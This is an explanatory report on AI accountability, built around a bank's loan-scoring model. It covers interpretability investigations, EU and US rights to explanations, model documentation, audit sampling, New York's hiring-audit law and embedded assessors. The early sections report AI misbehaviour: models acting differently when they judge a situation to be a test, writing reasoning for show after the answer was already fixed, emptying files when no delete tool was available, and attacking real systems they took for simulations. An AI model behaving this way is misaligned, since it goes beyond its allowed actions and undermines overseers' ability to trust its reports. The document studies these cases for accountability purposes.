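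Developers now apply such tools routinely. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an automated investigator that reads the model's internals behind each test transcript. A judge then scores, from 1 to 10, whether a given state shaped what the model did. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the state to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that by this measure, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

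Readings can also show that a model settled on an answer before it finished writing out its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that found models doing this and writing the remaining steps for show. If the income agent worked this way, its paragraph about payslips would have had no influence on the figure of 40,000.

A concept can be active inside a model without causing the action that follows. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an earlier Claude model that lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead. An internal pattern that researchers associate with guilt was active, but the model went ahead anyway. To establish a cause, researchers have to rerun the model with the internal pattern altered and see whether the output changes.

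Few banks can do any of this, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers and specialists who can interpret them. A bank that rents a model depends on the supplier's investigation or on outside evaluators to whom the supplier gives access. Rerunning the model is more realistic, provided the audit trail is complete. The bank should also ask for the model's full written reasoning, since some suppliers provide only a summary.

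### What an investigator may state

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It had inferred this belief from the models' written reasoning, which was one step beyond what the evidence showed. In September it withdrew the claim and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

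The table applies the same caution to the income agent. The figures are illustrative.

| Evidence | What the investigator may state | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the agent's steps | The agent received eight payslips and returned 40,000 as annual income | Any reason for the error |
| Written reasoning | Before answering, the model wrote that the payslips came to 40,000 for the year | The model believed that the payslips were complete |
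| Answers to later questions | Asked in these words whether an instruction affected the figure, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples | The instruction caused the error |
| Reruns with one change | Removing the instruction cut the error from 46 to 5 runs in 50, so under test conditions the instruction contributed to it | The instruction was the only cause, or the model would behave identically in live use |
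| Readings of internals | The readings are consistent with the model having registered the missing months | The model knew the figure was wrong and concealed it |

An investigator can claim more when methods with different weaknesses agree. If the agent's reasoning mentions the instruction and the error mostly disappears when the instruction is removed, the bank has good grounds for blaming the instruction. If the reasoning and the reruns conflict, the investigator should usually rely on the reruns to decide what affected the conduct, because they don't depend on the model's description of itself. In practice, however, Anthropic's investigators trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise say that they could not have understood their incident at all without the written reasoning. That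 reasoning gave them the idea that the model had mistaken a person for a persona, which they then tested with reruns.

None of these methods explains what people did. AISI had deliberately connected its exercise to the internet, with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. An account that covers only the model's biased reasoning leaves out the people who chose or checked those settings. At the bank, one person wrote "use documented income only" and another approved it, and the investigator has to ask them about it.

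Sometimes nobody knows why an agent acted as it did. In October 2026, OpenAI had full records of some misconduct by its agents but no satisfying explanation for it. A bank in that position should say so. It can still correct the applicant's income to 60,000, make a new decision and take the agent out of use until someone finds the fault.

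## Giving information to the people entitled to it

An investigator's findings don't help anyone if they stay in the bank's files. The refused applicant needs to know what to correct or change, the loan officer needs to know what a score of 0.15 means, and a borrowers' group may want to know whether the model uses postcodes. One document can't serve all three well, and each has different legal rights.

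### What EU data protection law gives the applicant

For now, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to the applicant than the newer AI Act. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. The applicant could use it to find that their income was recorded as 40,000 and point out that it should be 60,000, whether or not a model played any part in the refusal.

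Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. For all these decisions, Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

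At the bank, a loan officer confirms each refusal, so the bank might argue that its decisions are not solely automated. Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 under which token involvement does not count and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An officer who has accepted the model's decision 400 times in a row without reading the files therefore gives the bank little protection. If the officers do review the files, the applicant may lose the right to an explanation of the logic but keeps the right to see the data.

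### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the EU gave the leading ruling on "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret.

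The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this information was inadequate. The woman then had to go to another court to enforce that ruling. That court referred questions to the Court of Justice, which answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

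The enforcing court had appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check its account.

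The Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. People must be able to tell which of their data the system used, and an organisation must explain the system even if it is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

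The word "actually" matters as much as the demand for plain language. The agency had to explain how it reached the result the phone operator relied on, including why that result differed from the score it had shown her. A letter that described a different calculation would not meet this requirement, however easy it was to read.

The Court also rejected Austria's general rule that people have no access to information when access would compromise a trade secret. An organisation that claims a secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure covers other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. The bank therefore can't refuse to give an explanation just by calling its model confidential.

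These rights may change. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi objected that a European Commission proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi also reported that an early compromise text among the member states left out that change. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations can start only after that, and the existing articles apply until the two agree.

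### What Article 86 adds

The AI Act's right to an explanation covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it still applies after a genuine review by a loan officer. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the applicant can ask the bank for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These elements presumably include the officer's reasons as well as the factors behind the model's output.

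The right has several limits:

- It covers only the high-risk uses in Annex III, and leaves out critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
- It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Because of the last limit, AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may remain secondary to the GDPR. That seems too pessimistic for lending, where a person often makes the final decision and the GDPR's right may therefore not apply. A more serious weakness is that Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be or how soon the bank must give it. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumers' organisation BEUC calls for explanations that let people challenge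 a decision effectively. This reading is sensible and matches the Court's view of the GDPR, but no court has yet confirmed it for Article 86, which may have no practical effect before December 2027.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American credit applicants have had a narrower but more automatic right since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision.

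Under Regulation B, a lender may not explain a decision against an applicant just by citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also allows a lender to name a factor, such as "length of employment", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

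The commentary allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or with those who only just passed. With the bank's formula, this choice can decide whether debt payments or income ranks first, so two banks using the same model could lawfully give this applicant different main reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to newer models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on complex algorithms, took the position that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying it doesn't understand the model it used. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on a sample form when it wasn't the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

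The withdrawal did not repeal the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB justified the withdrawal by saying that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025). By that reasoning, withdrawing the circulars removed no rights. But the agency also announced that it was reducing enforcement, so a lender that sends vague letters now runs less risk of a federal investigation. Applicants can still sue, and the consumer law centre NCLC (2025) explains how their lawyers can continue to use the 67 withdrawn documents.

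### Two letters about the same refusal

The bank could produce its first letter directly from the decision log:

> Application 48213. Model version 3.2 scored your application on 3 March at 14:07. Inputs: income 40,000; debt ratio 50; job tenure 2. Score: 0.15. Threshold: 0.50. Result: refusal. Officer 7 confirmed the result at 14:11.

Every detail in the letter is accurate, and a careful reader might notice the wrong income. But the only reason the letter gives the applicant is a low score, which is not sufficient under Regulation B. It also leaves out how the bank used the three inputs, what would have changed the result and where to complain.

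A better letter takes more work:

> We have decided not to offer you a loan. A computer model scored your application, and a loan officer then reviewed it. The officer could have approved the loan despite the low score, but found nothing in your file that outweighed your debt payments. We used an income of 40,000 a year, which we took from your payslips, debt payments of 20,000 a year, and two years in your current job. If any of these is wrong, please tell us, because it could change our decision. We refused mainly because your debt payments take up 50% of your income, compared with 30% for the average applicant last year. Your income (the average was 50,000) and your time in your current job (the average was six years) also lowered your score, but by less. With the same income and job, your score would have been high enough if your debt payments had been 6,400 a year or less. With the same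 payments and job, you would have needed an income of about 61,000. An income of 50,000 and payments of 12,000 would also have been enough. We may change our model, so these figures are not a promise. You have until 3 June to ask our complaints panel to review this decision, and you can include payslips or other evidence. Nobody on the panel took part in the refusal, and the panel can reverse it. You will have an answer within 30 days. If you disagree with the answer, you can go to the ombudsman or, for complaints about your personal data, to the data protection authority.

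The first paragraph covers the model's role and the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires, but it is true only if the officer read the file. The second lets the applicant check the data, which is a purpose of Article 15 of the GDPR. The third gives the specific reasons that Regulation B requires and names the comparison group. The fourth follows the Court's suggestion about different data. A version for the United States would need different complaint bodies, the standard notice about discrimination and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender.

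Suppose the applicant replies with a full year of payslips showing 60,000. The corrected score is 0.48, and the bank refuses again by a narrow margin. The second letter is useful because it shows that reducing payments by only 800 a year, to 19,200, would be enough. The applicant could not have worked this out from the first letter.

Even the better letter does not justify counting two years in a job against someone, so the applicant would have to raise that with the panel.

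To find out whether a letter works, the bank should test what readers can do with it rather than ask if they found it clear, because people often say yes out of politeness. It could give 40 test readers the file of an applicant who earns 60,000, including the payslips. Half get the first letter and half the second, both with the wrong income. The bank then counts how many readers spot the mistake, how many can name a change that would lead to approval, and how many know where to complain. If 17 of 20 spot the mistake with one letter and 6 of 20 with the other, the bank has found a difference that a satisfaction survey would miss.

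### Instructions for the bank that uses the model

A bank that buys its model can't write the second letter without information from the supplier. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions for use, which for a scoring model would cover these points:

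| What the instructions must contain | What the bank could learn |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Whom to call about a fault |
| Intended purpose | The model is for salaried applicants, not for the self-employed |
| Tested accuracy, and what could affect it | Accuracy falls when many employers in one area close |
| Foreseeable risks to people's rights | People returning from illness may score low |
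| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Error rates for people with short job tenure |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | "Income" means gross pay for twelve months |
| Help with interpreting and explaining outputs, where applicable | Whether 0.15 is an estimated probability or only a ranking |
| Changes the provider has planned in advance | The provider will retrain the model every January |
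| Human oversight measures | Cases in which an officer should ignore the score |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | How often to install updates |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | Which log fields show a failed connection to the credit bureau |

The line about income could have prevented the income agent's mistake with the eight payslips. It costs the supplier one sentence.

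Qualifications such as "where applicable" weaken some of the duties. A supplier that never built a way to explain a score could argue that it has nothing to describe. The general duty to make outputs interpretable should still prevent the worst cases, but the bank shouldn't rely on that duty and should specify what it needs in the contract.

The officers need the instructions, and a 200-page document in the compliance department doesn't help them. The bank can test the instructions by giving ten officers a few invented files, including one from a self-employed applicant. If most of the officers still use the score for that applicant, the instructions have failed, even if they contain every item on the list.

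### Documentation for the public

Journalists, researchers and borrowers' groups have no refusal of their own to ask about, but they can notice problems that no single applicant would. They rely on published documentation. NIST is drafting a standard for this documentation, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), and released a first public draft in July 2026. It plans to submit a later version to the international standards process. Use of the standard would be voluntary.

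The draft contains one template for datasets and one for models. The table fills in the model template for the bank.

| Field | Status in the draft | What the bank could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Personal loan score, version 3.2, in use since 1 March |
| Intended use | Optional | Salaried applicants for personal loans; not business loans |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | For use by this bank only |
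| Design | Optional | Three inputs in one formula; no postcode |
| Training | Optional | 10,000 past loans, including 300 defaults after a factory closure |
| Evaluation | Optional | Error rates, overall and for people with short job tenure |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Weekly test on 50 invented applications; an address for reporting faults |
| Governance | Recommended | Who approved the model, and which outside body reviewed it |

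Only the first field is compulsory, so a bank that published only the name, version and date of its model would conform to the basic template. Amironesei and Dunietz designed the template this way for flexibility. They also provide a more detailed default profile, but an organisation can modify or replace it. A buyer or regulator that wants useful information should therefore specify the fields it expects as well as asking for conformity.

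The draft also doesn't cover systems as a whole. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, so the model template excludes the threshold of 0.5, the officer's review and the complaints panel. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had already criticised this approach, arguing that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST replies in the draft that practice at this level is less mature. That may be true of large systems, but a bank could describe its threshold and appeal route in half a page, and nothing prevents it from adding that description.

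Amironesei and Dunietz write that accountability depends largely on the scope, detail and accuracy of what an organisation publishes. Under Bovens's definition, it also depends on a forum with the power to act. A simple way to test whether the documentation is useful is to ask a borrowers' group to find out from it whether the model uses postcodes, how often it is wrong about people in new jobs, and where to report a fault.

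Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires another kind of disclosure. It covers interactive AI, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says that people must be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and that synthetic content must carry machine-readable marks. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to add the marks, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. The bank's chatbot therefore has to identify itself as an AI, but this notice doesn't explain to an applicant why the score was 0.15.

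### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

The results of experiments on explanations are mixed and depend largely on what the researchers measured. Participants often report more trust or satisfaction after an explanation, but their decisions improve much less or not at all.

In the largest of these laboratory studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its formula was either shown or hidden, but its predictions were the same in every version. People who saw the formula with two inputs were better at anticipating the model's predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely. People who could see how a model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The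 researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The bank's officers might likewise approve more of the model's errors if every score came with three plausible reasons.

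Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people recommendations from a nutrition app, with either a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The sample is far too small to settle the matter, but the result suggests that an applicant's confidence in a letter is poor evidence of its quality.

Counterfactual explanations, which the Court of Justice favours, do better. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a system that assessed whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions compared with no explanation, but no more than causal explanations did, such as a statement that the result was due to the number of drinks. People still trusted the counterfactuals more and found them more satisfying. So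 both kinds of explanation can teach people how a system behaves, but the greater trust in counterfactuals didn't reflect better understanding.

Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 participants a loan scenario and varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. The bank should therefore not expect the officer's name on a letter to reassure anyone, although the study measured how fair the decisions seemed, not whether people managed to overturn wrong ones.

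Evidence about real outcomes is scarcer. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers in the United States. Borrowers who received messages that their credit score was available to view made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores. The experiment shows that personal information about credit can change what people do, but it doesn't test explanations, since the messages concerned a score and not a refusal.

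The law is meant to help refused applicants find errors and win appeals, but none of these studies followed applicants to see whether an explanation helped them do either. The bank could test this itself by randomly sending 2,000 refused applicants one of two lawful versions of its letter, then comparing how many report errors in their data, how many complaints succeed and how many people reapply successfully within a year. If one version doubles the number of complaints and none of the extra ones succeed, it has probably raised false hopes.

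### Secrecy, gaming, privacy and overload

Explanations can give away trade secrets, as suppliers often object. The bank's formula has four unknown numbers, a constant and three weights. The first letter contains the applicant's three inputs and the score. A competitor who guessed the type of formula could calculate all four numbers from four different applicants' letters, apart from small rounding errors. The second letter omits the score, but its examples still show how the bank weighs debt payments against income.

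The letter with the weaker explanation also reveals more of what the bank wants to keep secret. A few letters reveal very little about a complex model in any case. Secrecy and explanation don't always conflict, because the bank can protect itself by choosing what to include. Where they do conflict, a court or authority can examine the secret under the procedure from the Vienna case.

A stronger objection is that applicants could game the rule. Suppose the applicant with the corrected income learns that yearly payments of 19,200 would be low enough. Extending an existing loan by a year or two would cut the payments by the necessary 800, but the applicant would pay more interest in total and be no safer a borrower. The bank can respond by using an input that is harder to adjust, such as total debt. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a related remedy in a field experiment in Kenya.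 Their decision rules accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour, and outperformed ordinary rules when people had a reason to manipulate them.

Many responses to an explanation are real improvements rather than gaming. An applicant who pays off a loan becomes a better risk, which the bank should welcome. Lying about income is fraud, but the bank prevents it by checking payslips, so it doesn't need to hide that income matters. Secrecy is much easier to justify in fraud detection, where a list of warning signs mainly helps fraudsters avoid being caught.

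Privacy limits what the bank can show and to whom. The expert in the Vienna case wanted other people's scores so that the woman could verify her own, but those people have privacy rights too. Published error rates can also expose individuals. If only three people from a village applied last year, a default rate for that village nearly identifies someone. The bank should combine small groups before publishing the rates.

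The risk of overload is well supported, both by the apartment experiment and by the regulators' preference for short explanations. But it is an argument about the first page, not about what people may see if they ask. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest separate versions for different audiences, a structure that lets readers skip parts, and tiered access. For the bank, tiers could look like this:

| Recipient | What they receive | What the bank may hold back |
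|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The second letter, and on request all their data and a fuller explanation | Exact weights and other people's data |
| Loan officer | Short instructions, the score and known weaknesses | Other applicants' files, unless needed for the case |
| Public | The completed model template, with the threshold and the appeal route | Personal data and details that would help fraudsters |
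| Examiner, data protection authority or court | Whatever it has the legal power to demand, including the model and the audit trail | Nothing within that power |

Tiers resolve most of the objections, but the applicant still depends on someone else to check that the letter is true. The woman in Vienna had reason to be suspicious because she was refused despite a score that showed very good credit. Someone who receives a consistent but false explanation has no such clue. An outside body therefore has to compare a sample of letters with the model that produced the scores, without waiting for a complaint.

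## Judging whether a system meets the criteria

An outside body that compares the bank's letters with its model is doing one part of an audit. A full assessment of the loan system has seven steps:

1. Fix the scope and the claims.
2. Obtain access.
3. Trace a random sample of decisions back to the data, the model version and the people who approved them.
4. Rerun some of those decisions.
5. Test the explanations that applicants received.
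6. Follow complaints to their outcome.
7. Report the findings, with consequences attached.

### Claims and access

Most of the claims can come from the ten requirements for the loan. For example, the bank could claim that it can trace every refusal since 1 March to a model version and to the person who approved the threshold. One untraceable refusal would disprove this. The audit should cover the loan officers, the complaints panel and the supplier, because auditing the model alone can't show whether anyone answers for its decisions.

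Developers of the most advanced AI models often give assessors little they can check at this step. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing these developers, because they rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify. OpenAI, one of these developers, advises evaluators to state which claim a test addresses. Lending systems are easier to assess because an assessor can check whether a threshold has a recorded approver.

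The claims determine what access the assessor needs. Tracing a decision requires the audit trail, rerunning it requires the right model version, and finding out why the bank chose 0.5 requires interviews with staff. The assessor should agree on this access in writing before starting, and record every request the bank refuses.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that people who can only send inputs and read outputs miss problems they could find with access to a model's internals, training data and documentation. At the bank, someone who can only submit test applications might discover that postcodes affect the score, but not that the head of credit risk knew about it.

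Software helps with only part of AI auditing. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed about 400 tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). Many of the tools help set standards or evaluate systems, but they often do little to support accountability work such as discovering harms or pressing for change.

### How many decisions to trace

The assessor draws refusals at random from a list that doesn't come from the log, such as the post room's record of letters, so that the sample can include refusals missing from the log. A refusal passes if the assessor can use the application number to find the data, the model version, the threshold and the people who approved them.

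Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of refusals fail this test. If exactly 5% failed, each random refusal would have a 0.95 chance of passing, and the chance that 59 in a row passed would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

That is just under 5%, so 59 passes out of 59 are enough. With 58 out of 58, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high. A sample of 59 works about as well for 500,000 refusals as for 5,000. The bank's own requirements use samples of 50, which would support a limit of 5.8% if all 50 passed.

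If one refusal fails, the assessor needs a sample of about 93 with no second failure. The chance of finding at most one failure among 93 would be:

0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 ≈ 0.050

An assessor who starts with 59 refusals and adds 34 more only after a failure gives the bank two chances to pass. A bank with exactly 5% untraceable refusals would then pass about 7.5% of the time. To keep 95% confidence, the assessor should decide before opening the first file to check 93 refusals and allow one failure.

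The larger sample is also fairer to a good bank. If only 1% of its refusals were untraceable, it would pass the test with 59 refusals about 55% of the time and the test with 93 about 76% of the time. Stricter limits need much larger samples:

| Highest acceptable share of untraceable refusals | Sample if none may fail | Sample if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

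A random sample can miss a short-lived fault. If the bank used the wrong threshold for one week of the year, there is a 32% chance that none of the 59 refusals comes from that week. The assessor should also pick files from the days around each change of model or settings, and report them separately because they aren't random.

Tracing doesn't test whether the reasons for a refusal were true or acceptable. If the bank refused people because of their postcodes, all 59 refusals could pass, and each could be traced to the executive who approved the list of postcodes.

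### Reruns, explanations and complaints

With a scoring model, the assessor can rerun all 59 decisions in a few minutes and expect identical scores. The assessor should enter the inputs personally and take the income from payslips for at least part of the sample. Otherwise the wrong income of 40,000 will produce the same 0.15, and the rerun will look like a success. A language model may give different answers each time, so the assessor has to run each case repeatedly and see how often it gives the original answer.

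To test explanations, the assessor needs letters the bank sent, not examples it prepared for the audit. The better of the two letters in the loan case told the applicant that debt payments of 6,400 a year would have been low enough. The assessor can enter 6,400 and see whether the score reaches 0.5. The assessor can check the reasons named in the letter with the faithfulness tests for scoring models.

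The assessor will find it harder to judge whether two years in a job is an acceptable ground for refusal. They can check that the bank wrote its justification before launch and that someone outside the modelling team accepted it. But a statistician may know little about discrimination law, so a lawyer should review the justification.

The assessor should sample complaints separately, including those the bank rejected or the applicant withdrew, and note who examined each one, how long it took, and whether the bank corrected the error everywhere and looked for other applicants with the same problem. If the panel upheld 12 of 30 complaints but the bank looked for similar cases after only two of them, then in most cases only the person who complained gets redress. The assessor should also search the call centre's notes for complaints that never reached the panel.

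### A report with consequences

The report should give one of three results for each claim: met, not met, or impossible to determine. The last result must not count as a pass, or the bank could improve its results by withholding files. The report should also state the sample sizes, which access requests the bank refused, and who paid the assessor.

The bank and the assessor should agree on consequences before the work starts, when neither knows whom they will affect. These are illustrative:

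| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The bank can't trace one refusal | It reopens that application within 14 days |
| It can't trace a second | Officers decide applications without the model until the bank has fixed the gap |
| A letter gives a false reason | The bank corrects every letter that gave this reason since the last model change |
| The bank withholds evidence | The assessor informs the board and the regulator |

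### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has provided evidence on compulsory audits since it took effect in July 2023. It covers employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish algorithmic bias audits of commercial products.

The audits measure only whether a tool favours some groups by race or gender. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75, below the 0.8 often used as a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The auditor doesn't have to find out why the tool rejected anyone, whether it picks good employees or whether a rejected candidate can challenge the result. An employer could therefore comply fully and still fall far short of both criteria.

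Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. *NYC AI Audit Law* by Fleischer-Black found results from five companies in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every audit they could find by early November 2024 and collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

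These numbers suggest widespread law-breaking but don't prove it, because the law applies only when a tool plays a predominant role in the decision, as Fisher Phillips explains. An employer can conclude that its managers play that role and publish nothing. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The bank could likewise cite its loan officers' signatures to argue that its staff make the decisions. An organization should not have the final say on whether an audit requirement applies to it.

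The city's own checks were weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a review of 32 companies, state auditors found 17 possible violations, while the responsible city department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 are only potential violations, but the size of the gap suggests that the result depended heavily on who did the checking.

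Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little enforcement on its own initiative. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The comptroller later looked at how the city governs its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to disclose which tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but a list doesn't show how many tools it omits. An assessor at the bank should compare the bank's list of models with its payments to software suppliers.

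### Scores for what AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was 37 in 2023, when the best company scored 54, according to Fortune (2023). It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release.

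Both swings coincided with changes in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking developers to submit reports instead of relying only on public documents. In 2025 they revised the indicators for the first time, as Stanford HAI notes, and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding companies doesn't account for the fall in Meta's own score from 60 to 31, though the new indicators may account for part of it. The evidence supports a decline in transparency, but probably not one of exactly 18 points.

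Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The four such companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions, which would be encouraging for a bank about to negotiate with a supplier.

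A buyer can't tell from the index whether the disclosures are true, or whether anyone can hold the developer to them. A company could score well by publishing a detailed appeals policy that it never follows.

### Who carries out the audit

The bank can use its own auditors, hire a firm or let outsiders work inside the organisation. In some sectors, the law may require an audit.

| | Who chooses and pays | What the assessor can see | Who gets the findings | Main weakness |
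|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation | Nearly everything | Managers and the board | The auditors work for the organisation they judge |
| Paid external audit | The organisation | Whatever the contract allows | The client, and others if it agrees | The firm wants next year's contract |
| Embedded assessor | The organisation chooses, but may not pay | Internal systems, within agreed limits | The public, after redactions | The organisation can narrow the access |
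| Audit required by law | Depends on the law | Whatever the law provides | A regulator, sometimes the public | The legal test may be narrow and enforcement weak |

Internal audits can stop a bad model before it reaches anyone. But Verma and colleagues point out that outsiders tend not to find them credible and that organisations rarely share the results. They also warn that an external audit after launch can delay repairs while the harm spreads. The bank should therefore have its own auditors test the model before launch and bring in outsiders soon afterwards.

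The EU AI Act will require the provider of a credit-scoring model to assess it before it goes into service. Independent bodies mainly assess biometric systems and regulated products. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model will therefore usually receive a declaration of conformity based on the supplier's own judgement.

Illinois has gone further for the companies that build the most powerful models. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so their effectiveness isn't yet known. The law doesn't cover a bank with a scoring model.

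### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside assessors would work inside their companies.

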